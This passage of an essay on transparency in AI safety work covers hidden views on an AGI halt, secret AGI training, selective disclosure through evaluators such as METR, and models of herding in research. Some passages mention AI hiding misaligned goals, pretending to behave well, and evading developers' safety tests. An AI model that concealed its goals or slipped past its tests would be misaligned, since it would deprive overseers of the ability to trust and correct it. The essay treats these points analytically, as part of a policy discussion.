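It is also unclear how many people held the hidden belief. Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations that readers could not check. Muehlhauser had preferred to consult Paul Christiano privately, and Leahy and Alfour called Christiano's silence "the loudest". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, but he thought this costly and politically difficult without clearer evidence of danger. One critic said that many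 of the people under attack expected well-designed regulation to bring the risk below 10 percent without an immediate halt. Another commenter was happy to say publicly that they would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years. An anonymous survey could have shown which of these views was common without requiring anyone to speak first.

The claim that people pressure one another to keep quiet had better support. One commenter had talked to several people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. In this commenter's account, many of them worried most about AI taking control from humans, but they emphasised biological weapons designed with AI because officials took that danger more seriously. Almost all were nervous about newcomers, because a congressional staffer who first heard a policy from amateurs who didn't understand Congress might dismiss it when a more experienced group proposed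 it later. The commenter thought this risk was real, but also that the range of respectable opinion would never change if everybody stayed within it.

The minimum-wage reply also requires people to be frank when asked directly, and commenters disagreed about whether they were. At a Senate hearing, a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, how much risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered that it was a really difficult question and that he didn't know, which may have been true. One commenter believed this answer concealed his real views, while another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

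Another objection is that researchers should say openly how likely they think a catastrophe is, but need not announce support for a halt that they consider bad policy. One commenter thought that it had helped when climate scientists said publicly that climate change was a real risk, but that pressing them to endorse a particular solution, such as shrinking the economy, had hurt the cause. Leahy and Alfour's argument applies only to people who privately favour a halt.

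Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made a milder version of the case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and take the belief less seriously. One reply agreed that speakers should be confident but warned against treating a belief as obvious when it is not obvious to the listener.

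### How a society loses the ability to discuss a danger

A society can fail to discuss a danger properly even when nobody is hiding anything. A 2020 research agenda on AI and existential safety uses the term "discourse impairment" for cases in which people and institutions fail to assess and deal with existential risks from AI because they have trouble communicating about them. The agenda lists this among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely, alongside unsafe races between developers. It gives four forms of the problem:

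- Alarmism: too many warnings turn out to be unreasonable, so people stop listening.
- Politicisation: opinions about the risk become attached to political parties, as opinions about climate change have in the United States.
- Fear of information hazards: researchers worry so much about spreading dangerous information that they cannot work together on safety.
- Association with science fiction: the danger sounds like the plot of a film, and people give it less thought than it deserves.

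Only the third is clearly an argument against secrecy. It also implies that some people who use Bostrom's vocabulary are creating a hazard themselves by being too cautious about hazards. Careless openness could make the other three worse. Leahy and Alfour's proposed press release might persuade some politicians, but it could also give others a position to campaign against.

Even researchers who judge risks accurately can seem alarmist. If they publicly describe ten separate dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of happening, on average nine will not happen. A public that remembers the warnings but forgets the percentages will conclude that the researchers raise false alarms. Researchers can reduce this effect by publishing probabilities and saying what would change their minds, but they cannot control what headlines leave out. Fear of the same reaction can make scientists too quiet, and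 there is some evidence that climate scientists have understated their estimates for this reason.

The agenda therefore supports open debate only if people conduct it with some care. As a remedy, it suggests monitoring whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly to each other and to the public, and whether public opinion about the risk matches expert opinion. It offers no technical research that would help and does not estimate how much any of the four forms adds to the danger.

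### Building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, argued for openness in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), though he had first believed the opposite. He defined AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would want to keep it secret for longer, while using the system to build still more powerful ones, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

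In this scenario, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted. An equally small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. These leaders and officials would have to decide, for example, whether the AI should still obey the people instructing it if they had become corrupt, and whose side it should take in a conflict between the company and the government. They would also have to judge whether a well-behaved AI was only pretending. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak information.

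Kokotajlo expected the president to be among those who knew, since this would protect the project from whistleblowers. A president who learned of the project from an employee's leak might shut it down, but one whom the company had already told would be more likely to regard the employee as a traitor.

He thought the most likely result was an AI that did not have the goals its developers intended, while the few people in charge believed it did. Some failures of this kind are fairly harmless because the developers notice and fix them, but in others the AI tries to stop anyone from noticing. Once AI is more capable than people and has wide access to a company's computers, a single failure that the AI tries to hide could be catastrophic. If the AI did turn out as intended, the same small group would have unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might misuse it, perhaps by asking the AI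 how to avoid a trial for the risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He changed his mind for several reasons. The race was largely happening anyway, and he now expected rivals to go about as fast as they could whether or not a company announced its progress. A serious slowdown would need international agreement. China's government would probably find out in any case, just as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while its leaders hid it from Congress. He had also oversimplified openness as a choice between total secrecy and releasing everything. Finally, he had not taken concentrated power seriously enough, because he assumed the answer was for good people to get to AGI first.

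His proposals, which he held less confidently than the argument, were quite specific:

- Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret, even if they could.
- Once its models reached a chosen score, a company would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models that the company used internally.
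- The company would publish a safety case, its argument for why the system did not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission.

Kokotajlo estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking the safety case and looking for faults in the models. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from a wider range of people.

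The claim that rivals would race just as hard regardless is the weakest part of the argument. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* pointed out that American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo's comparison involves a foreign government with a large spy service, so it is weak evidence about a smaller domestic company. Published results could also show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money, and competitors could train their own models on the outputs of a newly accessible one.

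Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, whereas everyone else can dismiss it as hype if there is no credible source. If that is right, the public would learn much more from disclosure than competitors would. The commenter also questioned whether a company with a larger lead would spend more on safety. The first reader still thought that openness might help reckless companies at the expense of careful ones, since a company that guards its secrets well may also take more care over safety. But the reader accepted that monitoring could greatly reduce misuse and that transparency would probably increase spending on safety. Neither had measured how much disclosure would speed up a rival, and the case for Kokotajlo's proposals depends heavily on that.

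Some readers doubted that openness would spread power. One argued that power over a superintelligent AI belongs to whoever chooses its goals, that telling the president might just move that power from a company to the White House, and that no existing voting system could give all of humanity a real say. This is a good objection to any hope that publicity would make AGI democratic. But Kokotajlo claimed only that a small group would find it harder to seize power if the rest of society knew what was going on.

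### What advocates would keep private

None of these writers wants to publish everything. Kokotajlo would keep a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, away from terrorists. He accepted that his proposals would let some bad actors learn of developments sooner, though he thought company leaders and officials would exaggerate this risk. Leahy and Alfour asked people to state their true beliefs about serious matters, which a company's leaders could do without publishing any code or research.

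Karnofsky keeps early drafts private. He has at least one other person read everything before he posts it, and he shows drafts to the people he names in them unless they are outright adversaries. They can correct mistakes and ask for a short delay, but they cannot veto publication. He believes this makes him more willing to criticise people publicly, because the criticism is more accurate and does less damage to his relationships.

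A public safety case is harder to deal with because, to convince outsiders that its tests would catch a dangerous model, a company may have to explain how the tests work and where they have failed. Kokotajlo argued that publishing such reasoning would not help China build AI faster. He is probably right, but publishing it could still help someone get a dangerous model past the tests.

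## The case for disclosing some things and withholding others

The case for selective disclosure rests on the claim that the harmful parts of a piece of work are often separate from the useful parts, or that the people who could misuse it are mostly not the people who could improve it. If this is right, researchers can keep most of the benefits of openness and avoid most of the harm.

A researcher who finds a way for AI systems to evade their developer's tests could disclose only part of what she knows. She could publish her argument for delaying the next model, give the method only to the developer, and ask an outside evaluator to confirm that it works. People have proposed deciding what to disclose by content, timing and audience, or letting an intermediary see everything and publish conclusions.

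### By content

Bostrom considered each kind of openness separately, and he had doubts about sharing science and source code because it could make safety measures harder for the leading developer to adopt. Suppose the leader finishes a very capable system and needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a year's lead, it can take the six months. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the lead may shrink to a few weeks. With enough competitors, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without safeguards. A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce performance, such as a method that makes an AI run a hundred times slower.

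Shared science makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom weighed this benefit against the loss of the option to slow down, and tentatively thought the loss mattered more for someone who mainly wants to reduce existential risk.

He came to a different conclusion about safety techniques because developers get less feedback about safety. A company that overestimates its model's abilities will find out when the model fails at a task, but a company that overestimates its model's safety may not find out until there is an accident. Outsiders can correct this optimism, and they may also care more about safety than employees who profit from performance. He welcomed openness about goals because it helps projects whose goals appeal to many people.

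He was more doubtful about openness about capabilities, which may make competitors race harder even if they learn nothing from it about how to build AI. It would also let a government see when it would have to take control of a project.

All of this assumes that a developer can be open about one thing without revealing much about another, and Bostrom made his advice conditional on that. Often this isn't possible, because there are reasons both to publish and to withhold the same information. If a company reports that AI has doubled the speed of its research, the public learns something important about how soon more dangerous systems could arrive. But the evidence for the claim may include how much computing power the company uses for each stage of training, and competitors could copy that allocation.

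### By time

In 2012, a commenter on LessWrong proposed that safety-minded AI projects should start open and close later. The commenter argued that an open project attracts more help and develops theory faster, while one that was closed from the start would probably never get going. But openness seemed clearly bad to the commenter once a project was close to building powerful AI. Because the theory of safe AI was then "nil", the commenter thought it was too early to stop encouraging open work. An early open period would also let researchers judge when they understood the problem well enough to begin the closed project. By then, there might be enough published theory to persuade brilliant young mathematicians to join.

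Another participant replied that this assumed there would be a final stage. People might decide not to try building such an AI, at least until technology had made humans more capable. If that was likely, the time to stop might already have come. Much of the open theory's value lay in preparing for the closed project, and without that project the theory might mostly help less careful developers.

Bostrom gave some support to starting open. If advanced AI is a long way off, anything published today will have spread widely by the time it matters, so early openness has fewer drawbacks. But he noted that keeping the option to close removes one of the main reasons for being open. Rivals have less reason to race if they believe a developer will share its results, but they will not believe this if the developer can change its mind. Starting open may also give up an option that starting closed would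 keep, because a developer can publish a secret later but cannot take back what it has published.

It may also be hard to know when to stop publishing. A recent disagreement about a different threshold illustrates the difficulty. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote about the risks of automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, responded in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could not be sure, even though Anthropic had set the threshold in advance and given it extensive private data. A field of researchers, most of them without such data, would find it even harder to agree on when to stop publishing.

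### By audience

A third approach is to share information only with chosen readers. Bostrom described arguments for and against limiting public involvement, without saying which side was right. Technocrats might want to limit it because they think wide debate produces "more heat than light", and they could cite genetically modified crops in Europe, where they believe public controversy held back a useful technology. Supporters of direct democracy could answer that the future of AI is too important to leave to programmers, technology executives and officials, who may have narrow interests.

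Researchers who circulate drafts among a few trusted readers are already choosing their audience. Karnofsky's experience suggests that they may not lose much by it, since nearly all of the useful criticism he received came from a small number of people who knew his organisation well. One objection is that authors tend to invite people who think like them.

Two people argued on the EA Forum about whether critics should show drafts to the companies they criticise, after a post reported MIRI's impression that DeepMind and Anthropic had done very little big-picture strategic thinking. One reader thought the author should have contacted the companies first, because it would have taken little time, most readers could not do it themselves, and the post was misleading if either company did have a strategy. This reader also argued that criticism from a well-known organisation is very influential even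 when it is flawed, which discourages less prominent people who disagree.

The author suspected that many regular commenters could get useful answers from company staff by sending a few emails, but was mainly concerned about how private review changes a piece of writing. A draft edited by many people tends to express what the group will endorse instead of what one person believes, and more respectable reasons replace the real ones. Readers may then count the same opinion several times, or conclude that a belief is common when it isn't. The author preferred that MIRI state its first impressions in public and lose credibility if they were wrong, and offered to add the companies' replies to the post.

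Both had a point, but they were mostly talking about different things. Whether a company has a strategy is a question of fact, which an author can check by email without softening any opinion. Karnofsky does roughly this when he lets the people he writes about correct mistakes but not veto publication. The author's worry applies mainly to judgments, which a company has an incentive to soften.

Another way to divide the audience is to limit how often researchers talk to each other. In 2019, a commenter on the article by Rozendal and colleagues suggested semi-independent teams that would exchange results only at intervals. Suppose three teams of five strategists compare notes every six months. If one team wrongly comes to believe that AGI is two years away, the other ten people will keep working from their own assumptions until the next exchange. By then, they may have evidence against the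 mistake. In some models of scientific communities, limited contact also preserves variety.

The disadvantage is that a correct argument can also take six months to reach the other teams. The delay matters more as AI development speeds up, because a warning that arrives six months late may concern a model already in use. Keeping the teams apart would also be difficult, since people who work on AI strategy often share funders and friends and read the same forums.

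### By intermediary

In a footnote to his 2017 paper, Bostrom suggested that a trusted neutral third party could monitor progress at different organisations. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2026, announcing in October that it had started to give a team from METR roughly the access its own employees have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Evaluators would see this material and then publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic wrote that they should be experts, own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

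Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators it works with. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

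Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, which came out on 5 November. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

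Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could say that the report had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help its competitors go faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the missing material hard even to describe without giving it away.

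The public still learned a good deal, since without the arrangement it would have had only Anthropic's own account of how fast its research was going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if there would otherwise have been no report.

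The public loses little by trusting METR's summary if any competent reader would have drawn the same conclusion from the hidden evidence. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. More readers would help most with evidence like this. titotal found errors in the *AI 2027* forecasts that hundreds of reviewers had missed, and could only do this because the code was public. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted part of METR's reasoning in the same way.

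The critic SE Gyges doubted that METR could hold Anthropic to account at all. In September, Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it had no authority the company could not take away, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

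METR does not charge Anthropic for its work, but it does accept free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. An evaluator that will need this access again has a reason not to anger the companies that provide it.

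METR's published work gives some reason to think that it will criticise Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It wrote that the evidence in the company's report was not adequate support. The survey of how staff used the models was too small, its questions were badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". At least in this case, METR was not too friendly to speak up. The point about authority remains, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

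Intermediaries also create a security problem. Each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, as with the unilateralist's curse, and an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and had probed its systems in May, failing to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

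### The comparison with computer security

Computer security experts have argued about selective disclosure for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell everyone immediately, which is called full disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, which is more widely accepted, the finder tells the software's maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes.

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains why security researchers came to distrust permanent secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anybody publishes an attack, so hiding it leaves users exposed to the next person who finds it. Publishing the flaw puts pressure on the maker to fix it and teaches other designers what to avoid. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole the design. Hall and colleagues accept that keeping a well-built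 system secret can make it somewhat harder to attack, but people who rely on secrecy tend to feel safer than they are.

The comparison with computer security fits the evasion method, which one company may be able to fix, but it works less well for AI in general. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley noted in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that only a small minority of security bugs are as widespread and structural as a problem like synthetic video. No single company can patch convincing fake videos. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison, since its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. They also acknowledge that security has no counterpart to the fear that spreading AI could threaten humanity's existence. Security experts learned to value openness partly by watching secretive systems fail, which would be impossible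 if the failure killed everyone.

Coordinated disclosure also differs from METR's arrangement in who controls publication. The security researcher is usually an outsider who already has the information and can publish it if the company does nothing. METR gets its information from the company, on the condition that the company may redact it. The researcher normally stays silent only for an agreed period, while a redaction may last as long as the company likes. An evaluator could likewise agree with the company on a date after which redacted evidence becomes public unless the company gives a new reason for withholding it. Training methods go out of date quickly, so publishing much of the evidence might no longer harm the company after a year or two, although by then it would also be less useful to the public.

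### Who draws the line?

In all of these schemes, someone has to decide what to withhold, and that person usually has something to gain from the decision. A company can classify embarrassing facts as hazardous, and an author can leave the harshest critic off the list of readers. Bostrom saw this problem in his own argument that an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might do better to keep outsiders away, because they would dilute its focus. He warned that the argument could easily support rationalisations, since most groups will see themselves that way whether or not it is true.

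This suspicion can rarely be tested, but METR was able to compare what Anthropic published in August with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

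The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic did think the true figure was probably lower. But leaving out the company's doubts made the acceleration look less worrying than it was. An outsider noticed the omission because they had access to both versions.

Earlier cases were more reassuring. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the company's redactions justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. So companies do not always use redactions to hide what matters. Omissions are harder to judge because, unlike redactions, they may not be visible to readers. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that it only summarised,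 and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not examine whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

The November redactions are also hard to judge because outsiders cannot work out Anthropic's motive from them. On Bostrom's argument about close races, a careful company would withhold evidence that could speed up other developers, but so would a company that only wanted to stay ahead.

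One remedy is to stop each organisation from writing its own rules. Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed 20 AI researchers after a dinner at which guests had played the review panel of an imaginary company, deciding whether to publish a risky advance. Some researchers favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others favoured sharing within trusted circles, but they agreed that any restrictions should follow a common standard. That agreement is striking given their differences, though the sample was tiny and the question was about research results, not strategy.

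Another remedy is to show the evidence to someone the company cannot dismiss. Mowshowitz thought Congress should want to see METR's full report, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would deal with Gyges's complaint about authority. But members of Congress would need experts to explain the evidence, and many of the people who understand it best work for the companies or have friends who do.

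## Whether open discussion makes researchers herd: models and experiments

Public debate may lead participants to think too much alike, even if it gives nothing useful to rivals or attackers. Economists and philosophers of science have studied how this can happen in groups whose members want the truth and can see one another's work. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, along with a few experiments, and none of it is about AI strategy. Depending on the model, people herd because they see conclusions without the reasons for them, because they want to agree with each other, or because they share early results too widely.

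### Copying conclusions

In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their private evidence and follows earlier choices. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives an independently developed model that is easier to calculate with.

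Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to endorse a proposed way of controlling advanced AI. The proposal is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each researcher has one piece of private evidence, which supports the right choice with probability q (more than one half) and is independent of everyone else's. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not why.

The first researcher has only her own evidence, so she follows it. The second can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own. Suppose the first two both endorse the proposal, and the third has evidence against it. She knows of two pieces in favour and one against, so she endorses it too. The fourth learns nothing from her choice, because she would have endorsed the proposal whatever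 her evidence was. He is therefore in the same position as she was, so he also endorses it regardless of his own evidence, as does everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

A cascade therefore begins with the first pair who agree. A pair is right together with probability q² and wrong together with probability (1 − q)², which gives:

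chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − q)² ÷ (q² + (1 − q)²)

If q is 2/3, this is 1/9 divided by 5/9, or 20 percent. A researcher working alone would be wrong 33 percent of the time, so watching others helps somewhat, but the error rate stays at 20 percent however many people follow. If 101 researchers with the same quality of evidence judged independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. The 101 people in a cascade together have just as much evidence, but most of them never reveal theirs.

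The exact chance of a wrong cascade depends on what people do when their evidence is evenly balanced. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, which raises the chance to about 29 percent, because later people can then infer less about the second person's evidence from his choice.

Real cascades are hard to identify, since people may also agree after seeing the same good evidence. A review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describes some likely cases. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. In a field experiment, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information.

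The problem mostly goes away if people publish their evidence along with their conclusions. The 101st researcher could then weigh a hundred earlier pieces of evidence and her own, and would be wrong about as rarely as the majority vote. Publishing evidence helps even if very few people do it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that a line of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade when q is 0.75. It is 81 percent with no public evidence, 86 percent if on average one piece of evidence as good as a single person's becomes public along the way, and 98 percent if on average ten do.

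A cascade rests on the evidence of the one or two people who started it, even if a million have joined since, so one new public fact may be enough to make the next person think again. A long-standing consensus formed this way can therefore collapse quickly, and its age and size are weak evidence that it is right.

On this account, publishing an argument for delaying an AI model does more to prevent herding than only signing a letter that calls for a delay. The benefit is probably smaller in practice than in the theoretical model, which assumes that every reason is independent and easy to evaluate.

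Researchers can also reveal more by answering on a finer scale. Cascades do not occur if each person's choice always shifts at least slightly with their private evidence. A researcher who can only endorse or reject a forecast may hide a lot of doubt, but one who gives it a 35 percent chance instead of 40 tells readers something about what she knows. A finer scale does not prevent copying in Banerjee's model, where people choose any number from 0 to 1 but are rewarded only if it is exactly right. Anyone who moves slightly away from another person's number loses the chance that it was correct, so people copy it exactly. A forecaster who wants credit for naming the exact year AGI arrives has a similar reason to copy someone else's year.

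The order in which people speak matters too. Suppose the first researcher's evidence is slightly more reliable than anyone else's. The second researcher then defers to her even when his own evidence conflicts with hers, and so does everyone after him. The whole group acts on her evidence alone and is wrong about 33 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. It would have done better if she had been no more reliable than the others, or if she had spoken later. A public report that appears before anyone has decided can have the same effect if it is only slightly more reliable than each person's own evidence, but a very accurate report helps everyone.

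To avoid this problem, some courts have had junior judges vote first. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, did this, and US Navy courts still do something similar. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that it may also help to hide early choices until everyone in an initial group has chosen. If 21 researchers with a q of 2/3 wrote down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong about 6 percent of the time.

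### Wanting to match other people

In the cascade model, people care only about being right. In reality, they may also want to match each other, often for good reasons. For example, a funder planning for AGI in 2032 will find it easier to work with organisations that use roughly the same date.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modeled this situation in 2002. Bikhchandani and colleagues list their model among those in which more information can leave people worse off. Each person has a private estimate and a public one that everyone can see. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise estimate tends to be closer to the truth. The public estimate has precision α and the private one has precision β. A person who cared only about accuracy would take a weighted average of the two, giving the public estimate a weight of α ÷ (α + β).

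Someone who also wants to match the others has a further use for the public estimate. Everyone else has seen it, so it helps to predict what they will choose. Let r be the strength of the wish to match, from 0 (only accuracy matters) towards 1 (only matching matters). If everyone reasons this way, the weight on the public estimate becomes:

α ÷ (α + β(1 − r))

If both estimates are equally precise and r is 0.5, the weight on the public estimate is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for someone who cares only about accuracy. Suppose a well-known public forecast has AGI arriving in 2030, and a researcher's own work suggests 2036. She would plan for 2033 if she cared only about being right, but she plans for 2032 because she also wants to match other researchers and expects them to stay close to the published date. Each researcher is acting rationally, but any error in the public forecast shifts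 the whole group's plans in the same direction.

Publishing the forecast still makes people much more accurate in this example. The average squared error is 1 if people have only their private estimates, 0.5 if they combine the private and public estimates in the most accurate way, and 0.56 if they put too much weight on the public one. The wish to match removes only a little of the benefit.

Lars Svensson made this point in 2006, in a reply arguing that the model generally supports transparency. Making the public estimate slightly more precise increases the average error only if its precision, α, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r) times the precision of each person's private information, β. Since (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never larger than one eighth, this can happen only when the public estimate is less than one eighth as precise as the private information. A public estimate at least as precise as the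 private ones always reduces the average error compared with having no public estimate. These results concern accuracy, which is what matters if society gains nothing from people matching each other in itself.

It is hard to know which side of Svensson's threshold a public forecast about AI strategy falls on. A careful forecast by several people is probably more precise than most readers' private guesses, but perhaps not than what employees of a frontier company know about its unreleased models. If those employees drop their own views to match a weak public consensus, other people lose useful information.

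A desire to match others may also affect what people read. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) mentions economic models with a similar structure in which this desire makes people keener to find information that is already well known. For example, a researcher with time to read only one report might choose the one everyone is discussing over an obscure one that could change her mind.

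### Agreeing too early on shared results

Sharing complete evidence can still cause problems if researchers stop investigating too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can happen in papers published in 2007 and 2010, using a framework that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal developed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor explain the models in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

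The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each doctor starts with a random belief about how likely the new drug is to be better. In every round, each gives 1,000 patients the drug she prefers, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to. Because the old drug's success rate is already known, only doctors who use the new drug produce useful evidence. If they all go back to the old drug, they get no more evidence and never learn that the new one is better.

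After s successes in 1,000 trials, a doctor multiplies her odds that the new drug is better by (0.501 ÷ 0.499) to the power 2s − 1,000. If there are 480 successes, the odds fall by about 15 percent. That alone is enough to send any doctor who was between 50 and 54 percent confident back to the old drug. Roughly one batch of 1,000 trials in ten will be at least this bad even though the new drug is better.

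In a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results, that batch can discourage all the wavering doctors at once. In a cycle, where the doctors form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results, it can discourage at most three. Others go on testing the new drug, and their results may eventually persuade the three to resume testing it. This is transient diversity, variety that lasts long enough for the group to find the best approach and then ends. The cycle is therefore more reliable but slower. If the model applies to semi-independent strategy teams, they would benefit in the same way.

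In the 2010 paper, Zollman found that the doctors can also preserve diversity by starting with stronger opinions, which take more evidence to change. A stubborn person who keeps testing an unpopular idea can be useful to everyone else, even if she has no good reason for her confidence.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the models with many more settings, at least 10,000 times each, and found that limiting communication helped only in a small range of them. In groups of ten, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 51 percent, and to zero at 52.5 percent. It also shrank when each doctor treated more patients in a round or when the group was larger. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 percent success rate, complete networks chose the better drug 99.12 percent of the time and cycles always did. But cycles took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with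 20 for complete networks, a delay few people would accept to remove an error rate of less than 1 percent.

So limited communication helped only when the problem was hard because there were few researchers, little data in each round, or two nearly equally good options. Cycles were never noticeably less reliable than complete networks in these simulations. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, however, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, and complete networks do better if they try it often enough. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this difference also disappeared when the better option was easier to recognise.

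They also argued that there are better ways to avoid settling too soon. It seems odd to hide data from researchers when data are scarce. A group could instead encourage some members to keep exploring the less popular option, or require a certain amount of evidence before anyone treats the question as settled. Both measures preserve variety while letting everyone see all the results. A funder could do the same by supporting an unpopular approach for a fixed period, regardless of how the early debate goes.

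### Saying one thing and believing another

Weatherall and O'Connor used the same kind of model but gave the scientists a wish to conform to their neighbours. Each scientist scores both options and picks the one with the higher score. An option's score is its expected success rate plus k(a − b), where a is the number of neighbours who chose that option last time, b is the number who chose the other, and k is the strength of the wish to conform.

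In simulations of ten scientists with randomly chosen connections, the better option worked 55 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent. When the scientists did not care about conforming, all ten came to prefer the better option in 96 percent of cases. When they did care, with k set to 0.1, all ten chose it in only 55 percent of cases.

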